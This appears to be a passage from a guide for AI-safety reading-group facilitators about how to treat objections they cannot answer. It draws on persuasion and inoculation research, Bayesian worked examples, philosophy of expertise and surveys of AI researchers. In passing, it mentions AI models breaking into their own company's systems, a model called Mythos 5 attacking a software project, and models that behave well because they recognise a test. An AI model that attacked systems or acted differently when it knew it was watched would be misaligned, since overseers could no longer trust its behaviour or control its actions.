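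Averages of this kind are a poor guide to any one meeting. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, analysed the same 107 comparisons together, with 20,111 people, and found an average effect of almost zero (−0.002). The benefit of refuting objections (an average of 0.08 in 42 comparisons) and the harm of merely mentioning them (an average of −0.05 in 65) cancel out. Weighted by the number of comparisons, the combined average is (42 × 0.08 − 65 × 0.05) / 107, or about 0.001.

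But results varied widely between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated that a new study of one-sided and two-sided messages could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27. They reviewed 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face, and for 28 of them, the option that did better on average could plausibly do worse in the next study. Specifying the audience or the type of message rarely removed this uncertainty.

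It also matters how fairly a speaker presents the other side. The British Psychological Society's *People on opposite sides* describes experiments on people whose attitudes rest on moral beliefs, who are usually less open to opposing views than other people are. A message that acknowledged their side removed this difference, but it worked no better than a one-sided message if it gave only weak arguments for their side, such as that gun ownership is bad because guns make upsetting loud noises. The experiments measured how open people said they were, not whether they changed their minds. Still, a facilitator who restates an objection in a silly form will probably do no better than one who doesn't mention it.

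### Inoculation

Refuting an objection may also affect how people respond to objections they hear later. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that hearing weak arguments against a belief, along with refutations, helps people resist stronger attacks later, much as a vaccine helps the body resist disease. He tested this on beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after meals. People who had read refuted objections resisted the later attack better than people who had read only arguments in favour. They even resisted objections that the refutations hadn't covered.

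Raising only objections that are easy to answer can inoculate participants against stronger ones. Suppose a group spends ten minutes refuting the claim that AI can't be dangerous because it is just code. A month later, one participant comes across Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly, takes it for another weak objection, and doesn't read it carefully. Inoculation has made the participant's belief more stable, which is good if the belief is true, as with the benefits of brushing teeth, but makes errors harder to correct if it is false or overconfident.

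Researchers have since used inoculation against false news. In an online game called Bad News, players spread misinformation to learn the tricks behind it. Early evaluations found that people rated false headlines as less reliable after playing, but someone who had become suspicious of everything would also rate them lower.

Suppose a participant hears ten arguments, five sound and five unsound, and accepts four of the sound ones and three of the unsound ones. After training, they accept three sound arguments and two unsound ones. They now reject more bad arguments but also more good ones, and they are no better at telling them apart.

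A study of 1,002 people in India found that the Bad News game helped players distinguish true headlines from false ones, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the two sets for about half of them. The players got no better at telling true from false. An earlier reanalysis by two of the same researchers found that, in most previous studies of the game, players became more suspicious but no better at judging headlines.

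Other evidence is more favourable. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered belief in false information, raised belief in true information and helped people distinguish the two. It covered inoculation in general rather than one game, which may partly explain why the findings differ. Seabrooke and colleagues also argue that the average ratings many researchers use can't fully separate better judgement from general suspicion.

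### Why persuasiveness doesn't measure accuracy

A persuasion experiment measures how far people move towards the position in a message, so a false message that moves them a long way scores better than a true one that moves them a little. If a facilitator rebuts Tom's objection about switching off a dangerous system and the whole group becomes more worried, the rebuttal was persuasive but may have been wrong.

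O'Keefe reports that strong arguments usually persuade better than weak ones, and that their advantage grows when people examine them closely. This gives facilitators a reason to slow down and let participants look for faults. However, he warns of complications in how researchers define a strong argument. An argument that impresses careful readers can also still depend on a false fact.

The headline experiments can measure accuracy because the researchers know which headlines are true. Nobody can yet check whether an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is right. But a group can check predictions about smaller questions that will be answered by the end of term, such as whether an AI company will report another break-in by its own models. Accurate predictions would be modest evidence of good judgement about AI, though they wouldn't settle the larger argument.

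### When a poor answer discredits a sound argument

An unanswered objection can also make participants less worried than they should be. Suppose a facilitator says that models want reward because developers train them with reward. A participant who has read Turner's essay knows that this doesn't follow, says so, and gets a confused reply. The participant may decide that the whole worry about wrong goals rests on an elementary mistake, although there is a sound argument for it that Turner's objection doesn't refute.

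Inoculation could make this worse. A sceptical participant who refutes a weak argument for AI risk unaided has received something very like McGuire's treatment, and may be less receptive to a better argument later. This is a guess, because researchers have mostly used inoculation to protect beliefs they consider true, but nothing in the mechanism limits it to true beliefs.

People can also dismiss a subject without refuting anything. The Finnish data scientist had a friend who did research on algorithms, and at her suggestion he read two well-known books on AI risk. He thought one of them was slightly nuts. He considered the author of the other, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a serious person, but didn't understand why Russell was worried when a machine learning professor at his own university wasn't. He concluded that the subject was too weird and that he would stay out of it. A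 good explanation of why the two experts disagreed might have kept him interested, but he apparently never got one.

After giving a bad reply, a facilitator can prevent some unjustified doubt by taking a few seconds to say, "That was a poor answer, and I don't want you to judge the argument by it." How much doubt an unanswered objection justifies is a separate question.

### A test that a group can run

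Organisers can use a few short surveys to tell whether participants changed their minds, hid their doubts or left. The surveys take each participant about half an hour in total over a term.

1. Before the first discussion, participants privately estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and rate how likely each premise of the argument is. Each person signs with a code that only they know, so that organisers can match their answers later without learning who they are.
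2. Participants repeat the ratings after any session in which an important objection went unanswered, and again in the last week. They also answer one extra question: "Do you have a doubt about this argument that you have decided not to raise here?"
3. Someone who didn't lead the sessions contacts everyone who has left, including those who came only once. They ask for the same ratings, under the same code, and for reasons from a list. The list includes "nobody answered my doubts" and "I felt pressure to agree" alongside "too much work". Participants agree to this contact when they sign up.
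4. In the last week, everyone writes down the best objection to the argument and the best reply, without notes. A person who actually holds the objection then judges, without seeing the writer's ratings, whether the statement does it justice.

The written objection builds on Chen's suggestion that organisers check whether participants can argue strongly for or against a claim. One of Banerjee's commenters similarly proposed checking whether people can explain their beliefs in their own words or just repeat phrases they have heard. Someone who has become very worried but can't state one good objection has probably relied on trust or heard only one side.

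| What the organisers find | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The group's mean rises, but nobody's own rating has changed | Sceptics left |
| Participants agree aloud but report doubts they won't raise | Hidden doubts |
| Individual ratings rise, and few people can state a good objection | Deference |
| Individual ratings change, and people can state the objection and say what moved them | Changed minds |

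More than one row can apply to the same group, or even to the same person.

Following up with people who left is important because each reply narrows the range of possible final means for the whole group. In the example with twelve participants, the five who left could have ended up with any estimate from 0% to 100%. Without their answers, the organisers know only that the final mean for all twelve lies between 17.5% and about 59%.

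Surveys can affect participants' answers. In one series of experiments, supporters of homeopathy read evidence for and against it. The order of the evidence affected their final opinion only when researchers had asked them partway through how much they trusted the science. Asking for a rating after every session could similarly make participants feel committed to a number, so it is better to ask rarely.

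### What a small group cannot show

In the example, four of six sceptics left, compared with one of six worried participants. This is weak evidence that the course drives sceptics away. If five of the twelve had left at random, at least four of them would have been sceptics about 12% of the time (96 of 792 possible combinations). An organiser who runs eight such groups should expect to see this pattern about once by chance.

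Changes in belief are just as hard to detect. Seabrooke and colleagues calculated that they needed to test 147 people before and after to be fairly sure of detecting an average change of 0.3 standard deviations. The smallest change a study can reliably detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so with twelve people who all complete both surveys, the change must be at least √(147/12) = 3.5 times as large. If individual estimates typically shift by about 15 percentage points in either direction, a study could reliably detect an average change of 4.5 points with 147 people, but would need a change of about 16 points with twelve. A result of "no significant change" from one group that size is therefore weak evidence that beliefs stayed the same.

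Even a large survey wouldn't show that unanswered objections caused changes in beliefs or attendance. People who raise difficult objections may already be more sceptical or have busier courses, and they might have left even with excellent answers.

An open-question log makes a fairer comparison possible. When two people ask questions in the same week and the facilitator has time to research only one before the next meeting, the facilitator can toss a coin to choose which to answer first and answer the other a week later. Before the second answer is given, the organisers compare the two people's ratings and attendance. Because chance decides who waits, the people who get early answers shouldn't differ systematically from those who don't, and the delay is never more than a week. Five groups that did this every week for eight weeks would produce at most 40 pairs, and fewer independent ones if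 the same people kept asking. About four networks of that size would have to pool their records to reach 147 pairs.

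## What an unanswered objection is evidence of

Suppose Tom objects that a company would notice a dangerous AI system and switch it off, and his facilitator has no reply. Tom now has some evidence that his objection is sound. The evidence is weak if the facilitator would probably have had no reply even if the objection were unsound, and beginners often can't answer objections that have good answers.

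### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how weak the evidence is. Let a good answer be one that would show a well-informed, fair-minded person where the objection goes wrong. Before anyone replies, Tom thinks a good answer is as likely to exist as not. He then guesses how often a facilitator and a specialist would fail to convince him:

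| Who replies | Fails if a good answer exists | Fails if none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | 70% | 95% |
| Specialist | 15% | 90% |

All these numbers are illustrative. The last column stays below 100% because people sometimes convince Tom with a bad answer.

If the facilitator fails, the probability that no good answer exists rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.475 / 0.825 ≈ 58%

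If a specialist fails instead, it rises to 0.45 / 0.525, or about 86%.

Tom also needs to decide how a good answer would affect his estimate of the risk. Suppose he would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% if his objection has a good answer and at 4% if it doesn't. The lower figure is above zero because his objection doesn't apply to other dangers, such as deliberate misuse of AI. He therefore starts at 7%, halfway between the two.

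| What happens | Chance that no good answer exists | Tom's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has replied yet | 50% | 7% |
| The facilitator fails | 58% | 6.5% |
| The specialist fails | 86% | 4.9% |
| The facilitator convinces him | 14% | 9.1% |
| The specialist convinces him | 11% | 9.4% |

The facilitator's failure lowers Tom's estimate by half a percentage point, while a convincing answer would have raised it by about two. The failure changes his estimate less because he expected it, since his assumptions imply that the facilitator fails 82.5% of the time. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible new estimates must average 7%, his estimate before the meeting. If Tom could predict that the meeting would leave him less worried on average, he should already be less worried.

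A convincing answer loses most of its value as evidence if the facilitator is good at bluffing. Suppose the facilitator can give a convincing answer 30% of the time when a good one exists and 25% of the time when none does. Hearing one then raises Tom's estimate only from 7% to 7.3%.

Failure to answer an objection is stronger evidence when the facilitator has had time to prepare. Suppose that when a good answer exists, the facilitator would still be stuck after a week's research only 30% of the time. Being stuck after that week then raises the probability that there is no good answer to 76% and lowers Tom's estimate to 5.4%. An entry in the open-question log that is still open after serious work is therefore much stronger evidence than silence in the meeting.

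Failures by several facilitators can be stronger evidence than a failure by one. Each facilitator's failure multiplies the odds that no good answer exists by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, and a specialist's failure multiplies them by 6. Six failures by independent facilitators would therefore be about as strong evidence as one failure by a specialist. But facilitators who learned the subject from the same syllabus aren't independent. If the answer isn't in the syllabus, they will all fail for the same reason, and the sixth failure adds very little evidence to the first.

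The example treats an answer as either good or not, and this simplification matters a lot in practice. When informed people disagree, as they do about how fast AI will spread, the best available reply may convince half of them and weaken the objection without defeating it.

### Judging by who wins the exchange

Participants who can't follow a technical argument may still notice who seems to be winning it. The philosopher Goldman (2001) examines what they can learn from this in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople should choose between experts who disagree. Goldman points out that much of an expert's argument consists of claims that a layperson can't check, so the layperson usually can't justify believing the conclusion directly, by checking the premises and reasoning.

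However, the way the experts argue can provide indirect justification. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other offers none. A layperson can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the pattern suggests that the first expert knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as a sign of expertise, though not proof. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too.

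A layperson watching a debate first infers from the performance that the winner has more expertise, and then infers from the expertise that the winner's conclusion is probably true. In a student group, the second inference is the weak one. If a PhD student defeats an undergraduate facilitator in an argument about reward models, the others can reasonably conclude that the PhD student knows more about reward models, but they can't conclude much about AI risk, because the facilitator was never the best person to defend the case for AI risk. A debate between two invited specialists would be better evidence.

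The same caution applies when the sceptic has no reply. The facilitator may be fluent mostly because they have heard the objection five times and rehearsed an answer from a shared document, while the participant thought of the objection that evening.

Goldman also helps explain when it is reasonable to believe that someone else has an answer. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that the layperson can still have other reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. A participant who has watched a specialist deal carefully with four similar objections has some grounds for expecting a good answer to a fifth. A participant without any such experience has much weaker grounds for assuming that somebody clever must have thought of an answer.

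Arguments are only one of the five sources of evidence Goldman lists. The others are agreement among further experts, assessments by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He warns against simply counting experts, because a thousand followers who believe whatever their guru believes add nothing to the guru's own word. Ten organisers who all took their views from one book are in a similar position.

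Critics doubt that laypeople can use these sources well enough. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that laypeople do badly when they try to settle a technical question themselves, but argues that trying to work out which expert is more reliable won't dependably improve their judgement either. The philosopher Guerrero asks what laypeople should do when every expert may be biased, or when they can't tell which ones are. He suspects this is usually the case.

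AI experts often have a stake in the debate. Many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that sell them, and many who have studied catastrophic risk work for organisations that exist to reduce it. A participant who can't decide which group to believe on the main question can still learn a lot from the points both groups accept, especially those that are inconvenient for one of them.

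### Keeping a belief despite an argument one can't fault

Facilitators who can't answer an objection have to decide whether to keep the belief it challenges. Fantl argues in his 2018 philosophy book, *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, that it can be perfectly reasonable to keep a belief after failing to defend it, though this may seem dishonest. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" when someone has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't locate a mistake. Many people find Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves apparently flawless, yet they still know that things move. Fantl thinks people can also retain knowledge about controversial subjects despite such arguments.

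When an argument baffles a novice, that is hardly any evidence that the argument is right, because misleading arguments baffle novices all the time. Similarly, one coin flip that lands heads is hardly any evidence that the coin is weighted, because fair coins land heads half the time. A thousand heads in a row would be overwhelming evidence, because a fair coin would almost never do that.

Suppose a novice and an expert each begin 95% sure that an argument is misleading. If the argument is sound, each has an 80% chance of finding no mistake in it. If it is misleading, the novice has a 60% chance of finding no mistake, and the expert has only a 5% chance. Both examine the argument and find no mistake.

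| | Calculation | Chance that the argument is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.95 × 0.60 / (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.80) | 93% |
| Expert | 0.95 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80) | 54% |

An expert who can't find the mistake in an objection has less reason to think there is one, so only the novice can reasonably carry on much as before. Fantl accepts this slightly uncomfortable result.

This principle protects only people who already had enough support to know the claim and are competent to judge that support, so it doesn't give facilitators general permission to ignore difficult objections. Fantl has in mind beliefs such as that vaccines don't cause autism, which laypeople can know from the testimony of experts who agree. Experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a facilitator can't come to know it from eight weeks of readings. Most facilitators' views about AI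 risk are less secure than the belief about vaccines, so they should be willing to revise them a little when they can't answer an objection.

The principle gives the sceptic no more protection. A participant who can't fault the facilitator's reply may still find the idea of an AI catastrophe obviously absurd, and Fantl thinks a feeling of obviousness can sometimes provide knowledge. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), he responds to the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, who objects that amateurs' feelings about a specialised subject are unreliable because they haven't had enough contact with the relevant facts. Fantl answers that people can know some acts are horribly wrong without being experts in ethics. That seems right, but people have a lifetime's experience of how others behave. Ballantyne's objection looks stronger when applied to AI, because nobody has experience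 of living with AI systems more capable than themselves.

People who rely on an absence of evidence aren't protected from arguments they can't answer either. Fantl gives the example of a mammal with 37 legs. The lack of evidence for such an animal is a good reason to think it doesn't exist, but not for somebody who sees one. Similarly, a sceptic whose main reason is that nobody has ever given them a good argument for AI risk loses that reason on meeting an argument they can't fault. A facilitator who believes in the risk mainly because nobody has refuted it also loses that reason on meeting an objection they can't answer.

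An objection is also stronger evidence against a claim when its existence is surprising. Fantl describes a patient whose surgeon has diagnosed a broken wrist, and who then sees an X-ray labelled "No visible fracture". The patient can't interpret X-rays but should still become less sure of the diagnosis, because an X-ray like that is surprising if the wrist is broken. Controversial claims can be expected to have clever opponents, so a participant who knew that the case for AI risk was controversial learns less from a first serious objection than one who thought every informed person accepted it.

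Ballantyne raises another difficulty. An amateur may think that an expert who couldn't fault the argument would have to change their mind, and wonder why knowing less should excuse an amateur from doing the same. Fantl replies that the amateur can assume an expert would find the mistake, but concedes that the amateur may lose knowledge on learning that an expert looked for one and found none. A facilitator who sends an objection to a specialist therefore has to be ready for the specialist to fail, because the facilitator's inexperience would then no longer explain why the objection is unanswered.

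### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

A determined facilitator will usually find some reply to an objection by the following week. Kelly explains in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* why this can be a problem even when the reply is correct. Kelly begins with an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same studies on whether it deters murder. The evidence was mixed, yet the two sides moved further apart.

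They examined the studies they disliked more closely than the others, and often found real weaknesses. They also tend to look for other explanations of unwelcome facts. If a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour, a supporter may accept deterrence as the reason, while an opponent looks for other differences between the states.

Kelly uses a character from Plato to distinguish an unreasonable way of rejecting an argument from a reasonable one. Cebes is convinced that people don't have immortal souls, and Socrates argues that they do. Cebes might reason that because the conclusion is false, the argument must contain a mistake. Kelly thinks this is generally unreasonable, though he allows exceptions for arguments like Zeno's. Alternatively, Cebes's conviction might make him search until he finds an actual ambiguity in the argument. He would then be right to reject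 the argument, because the ambiguity is there regardless of why he looked for it.

Kelly and Fantl disagree about how far the exceptions extend. Kelly objects that someone who dismisses evidence because of what they already believe lets the order in which they encounter evidence decide their opinion. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, a person who trusts the first one they meet and dismisses the other will hold a view that depends on whom they met first. Introductory fellowships usually present the case for AI risk before the objections. A participant who dismisses an objection because they have already accepted the case should consider whether they would have dismissed the case if they had heard the objection first.

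Fantl nevertheless accepts that people should disregard an argument when they know it is misleading. He thinks this knowledge can survive because evidence that someone should have expected to encounter does little to undermine it. The disagreement matters less for AI risk than for his favourite examples, since few people in an alignment group know that their views on AI risk are true. Someone who starts out 60% confident in a claim should take Kelly's warning about order seriously.

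The more difficult case is a careful person who examines all the evidence honestly but scrutinises some of it harder. A worried facilitator may take Mythos 5's attack on a real software project as straightforward evidence that developers can't give models the right goals, while a sceptic looks for another explanation, such as the word "persona" in the summary the model was working from. When another model behaves well in a test, the facilitator suspects that it recognised the test, and the sceptic takes the good behaviour at face value.

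Each of them may correctly judge the evidence they have, but each has collected a lopsided set. Kelly concludes that people who know about this tendency should be less confident in any belief it is likely to have favoured. He thinks someone who has never heard of it can still be reasonable, just as a person can reasonably trust a friend without knowing that the friend passes on only bad news about a neighbour. Lord, Ross and Lepper thought people could fairly give more credit to studies that fit a well-supported belief. Kelly rejects this because it brings back the problem of order.

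An open-question log can have the same lopsided effect. The group researches objections that participants raise but never scrutinises claims in the readings that nobody questions. It could therefore become too confident even if every reply in the log is accurate. One remedy is to choose an unquestioned claim from the readings each week and spend as much effort looking for the best objection to it as the group spends on a logged question. A sceptic who has found real mistakes in five arguments for AI risk can likewise look for the best objection to their favourite argument against it.

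### What happens when people ask experts

The specialist in Tom's example knew the relevant argument well, but many AI researchers don't. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or advanced training in machine learning, most of them academics. Respondents rated their familiarity with several ideas and their agreement with nine statements. Most (63%) had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the premise about power-seeking, and only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well.

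A professor of machine learning could be an excellent person to ask about a training algorithm, yet may fail to answer an objection about power-seeking for the same reason as the facilitator. Suppose an AI researcher has a 37% chance of knowing the argument as well as the specialist does, and otherwise does no better than a facilitator. The researcher then fails about 50% of the time if a good answer exists and 93% of the time if none does. After a failure, the chance that no good answer exists rises to 65% and Tom's estimate of the risk falls to 6.1%, which is closer to the result of asking the facilitator again than to that of asking the specialist.

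Field found that answers fell into two broad outlooks, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and another that treats it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. People who thought that developers could always switch off a misbehaving system also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Opinions divided on several of the statements:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
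| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| People can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

Tom's objection is close to the last statement, so about a third of these experts might agree with him. Most would still agree with his facilitator that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Since 77% and 43% add up to more than 100%, some people must hold both views, or at least think the risks are worth worrying about but exaggerated.

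Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the respondents who knew a lot about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), only 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the link between knowledge and worry was weak overall. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that others overstate the risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry may also come first and lead people to read more safety research. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, and their reported averages are all consistent with a group of only seven people.

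Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three warned about advanced AI or technology in general, and the fourth was an ordinary news article for comparison. Agreement shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the texts had any effect. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, so it could easily have missed a small effect. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

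A much larger survey shows similar disagreement. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. A participant who asks one AI researcher for an estimate could therefore get almost any number. These surveys are also a poor guide to what researchers think after the incidents of summer 2026.

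#### When sceptics and worried people argue for weeks

A survey records what people think before anyone has tried to answer their objections. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament instead had 169 people exchange arguments in teams for months. About half were specialists in various catastrophic risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. At the end, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

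*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week collaboration in spring 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They read each other's material, discussed it and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's estimate was still about 170 times as high as the sceptics', down from 250 times at the start.

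These people had far more time than a fellowship allows and access to much better replies, yet eight weeks of discussion barely moved them. So if a participant and a facilitator both remain unconvinced after a ten-minute reply, that doesn't show that either the reply or the objection was bad. The study can't show whether each side had good answers that the other failed to appreciate, or whether some objections on each side had no good answer. The institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so participants with less settled opinions may well change their minds more.

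Track records, the last of Goldman's five sources, might have shown which group to trust. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6%. It happened that July. But people who had made more accurate short-term predictions weren't noticeably more or less worried about extinction. The specialists' somewhat better guess about mathematics is some reason to listen to them about the speed of AI progress, but much less reason to accept their estimate of the danger.

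### Three things to doubt

An unanswered objection can lead a participant to doubt the argument it targeted, the conclusion that AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, or the competence of the group. People easily move from one of these doubts to another, but the failure to answer can be strong evidence for one and almost no evidence for the others.

| What happened | The argument | The conclusion | The group's competence |
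|---|---|---|---|
| A participant shows that training with reward doesn't make a model want reward, and the facilitator agrees | Strong doubt | Little doubt, because another version survives | Little doubt |
| A specialist who knows the subject can't answer Tom | Considerable doubt | Some doubt | Little doubt |
| The facilitator promises Tom an answer and never mentions it again | Little doubt | Little doubt | Strong doubt |

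Experts sometimes reject an argument but still accept its conclusion. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Yet all 17 were at least somewhat persuaded that AI poses an existential risk. Some worried more about extreme inequality, political instability or people gradually losing influence. McLean looked for people who already took the risk seriously, so the interviews can't show how common it is to reject the takeover story and still believe in the risk.

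Returning to the case's premises helps participants see which parts of it an objection should make them doubt. *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, a set of slides on thinking through the case for oneself, recommends splitting each claim into smaller ones and looking for counterarguments. Tom's objection denies only the premise about failure of control. If he is right, the technology will arrive no sooner or later, but the case fails unless there is another route to catastrophe.

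A participant can also doubt the conclusion without faulting any particular step. They might point out that most predictions of human extinction have been wrong, and that clever arguments for surprising conclusions usually contain a mistake. These are fair reasons to start with a low estimate, but they don't justify avoiding every argument, because they would apply equally well to a true warning.

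Tom needs different evidence to judge the group's competence than to judge either of these. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that the group handles disagreement carefully. Suppose also that a careful group fails to answer a hard objection in the meeting 80% of the time, and a careless one 85% of the time. A failure to answer then lowers his confidence only from 50% to 48%. But suppose a careful group returns by the promised date, with an answer or an honest "still open", 90% of the time, and a careless group 30% of the time. If the group does not return by then, Tom's confidence falls from 50% to about 13% (0.1 / 0.8). If it does, his confidence rises to 75% (0.9 / 1.2).

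Doubts about the group should affect Tom's view of AI risk to the extent that he relied on the group in forming it. If he accepted a claim because the organisers seemed to know what they were talking about, he has lost much of his reason for believing it. If he followed the argument and checked the main sources himself, he can think the organisers careless and still believe their conclusion. Most people are somewhere in between, since even a careful participant relies on others to choose the readings, and a careless group may have chosen them badly.
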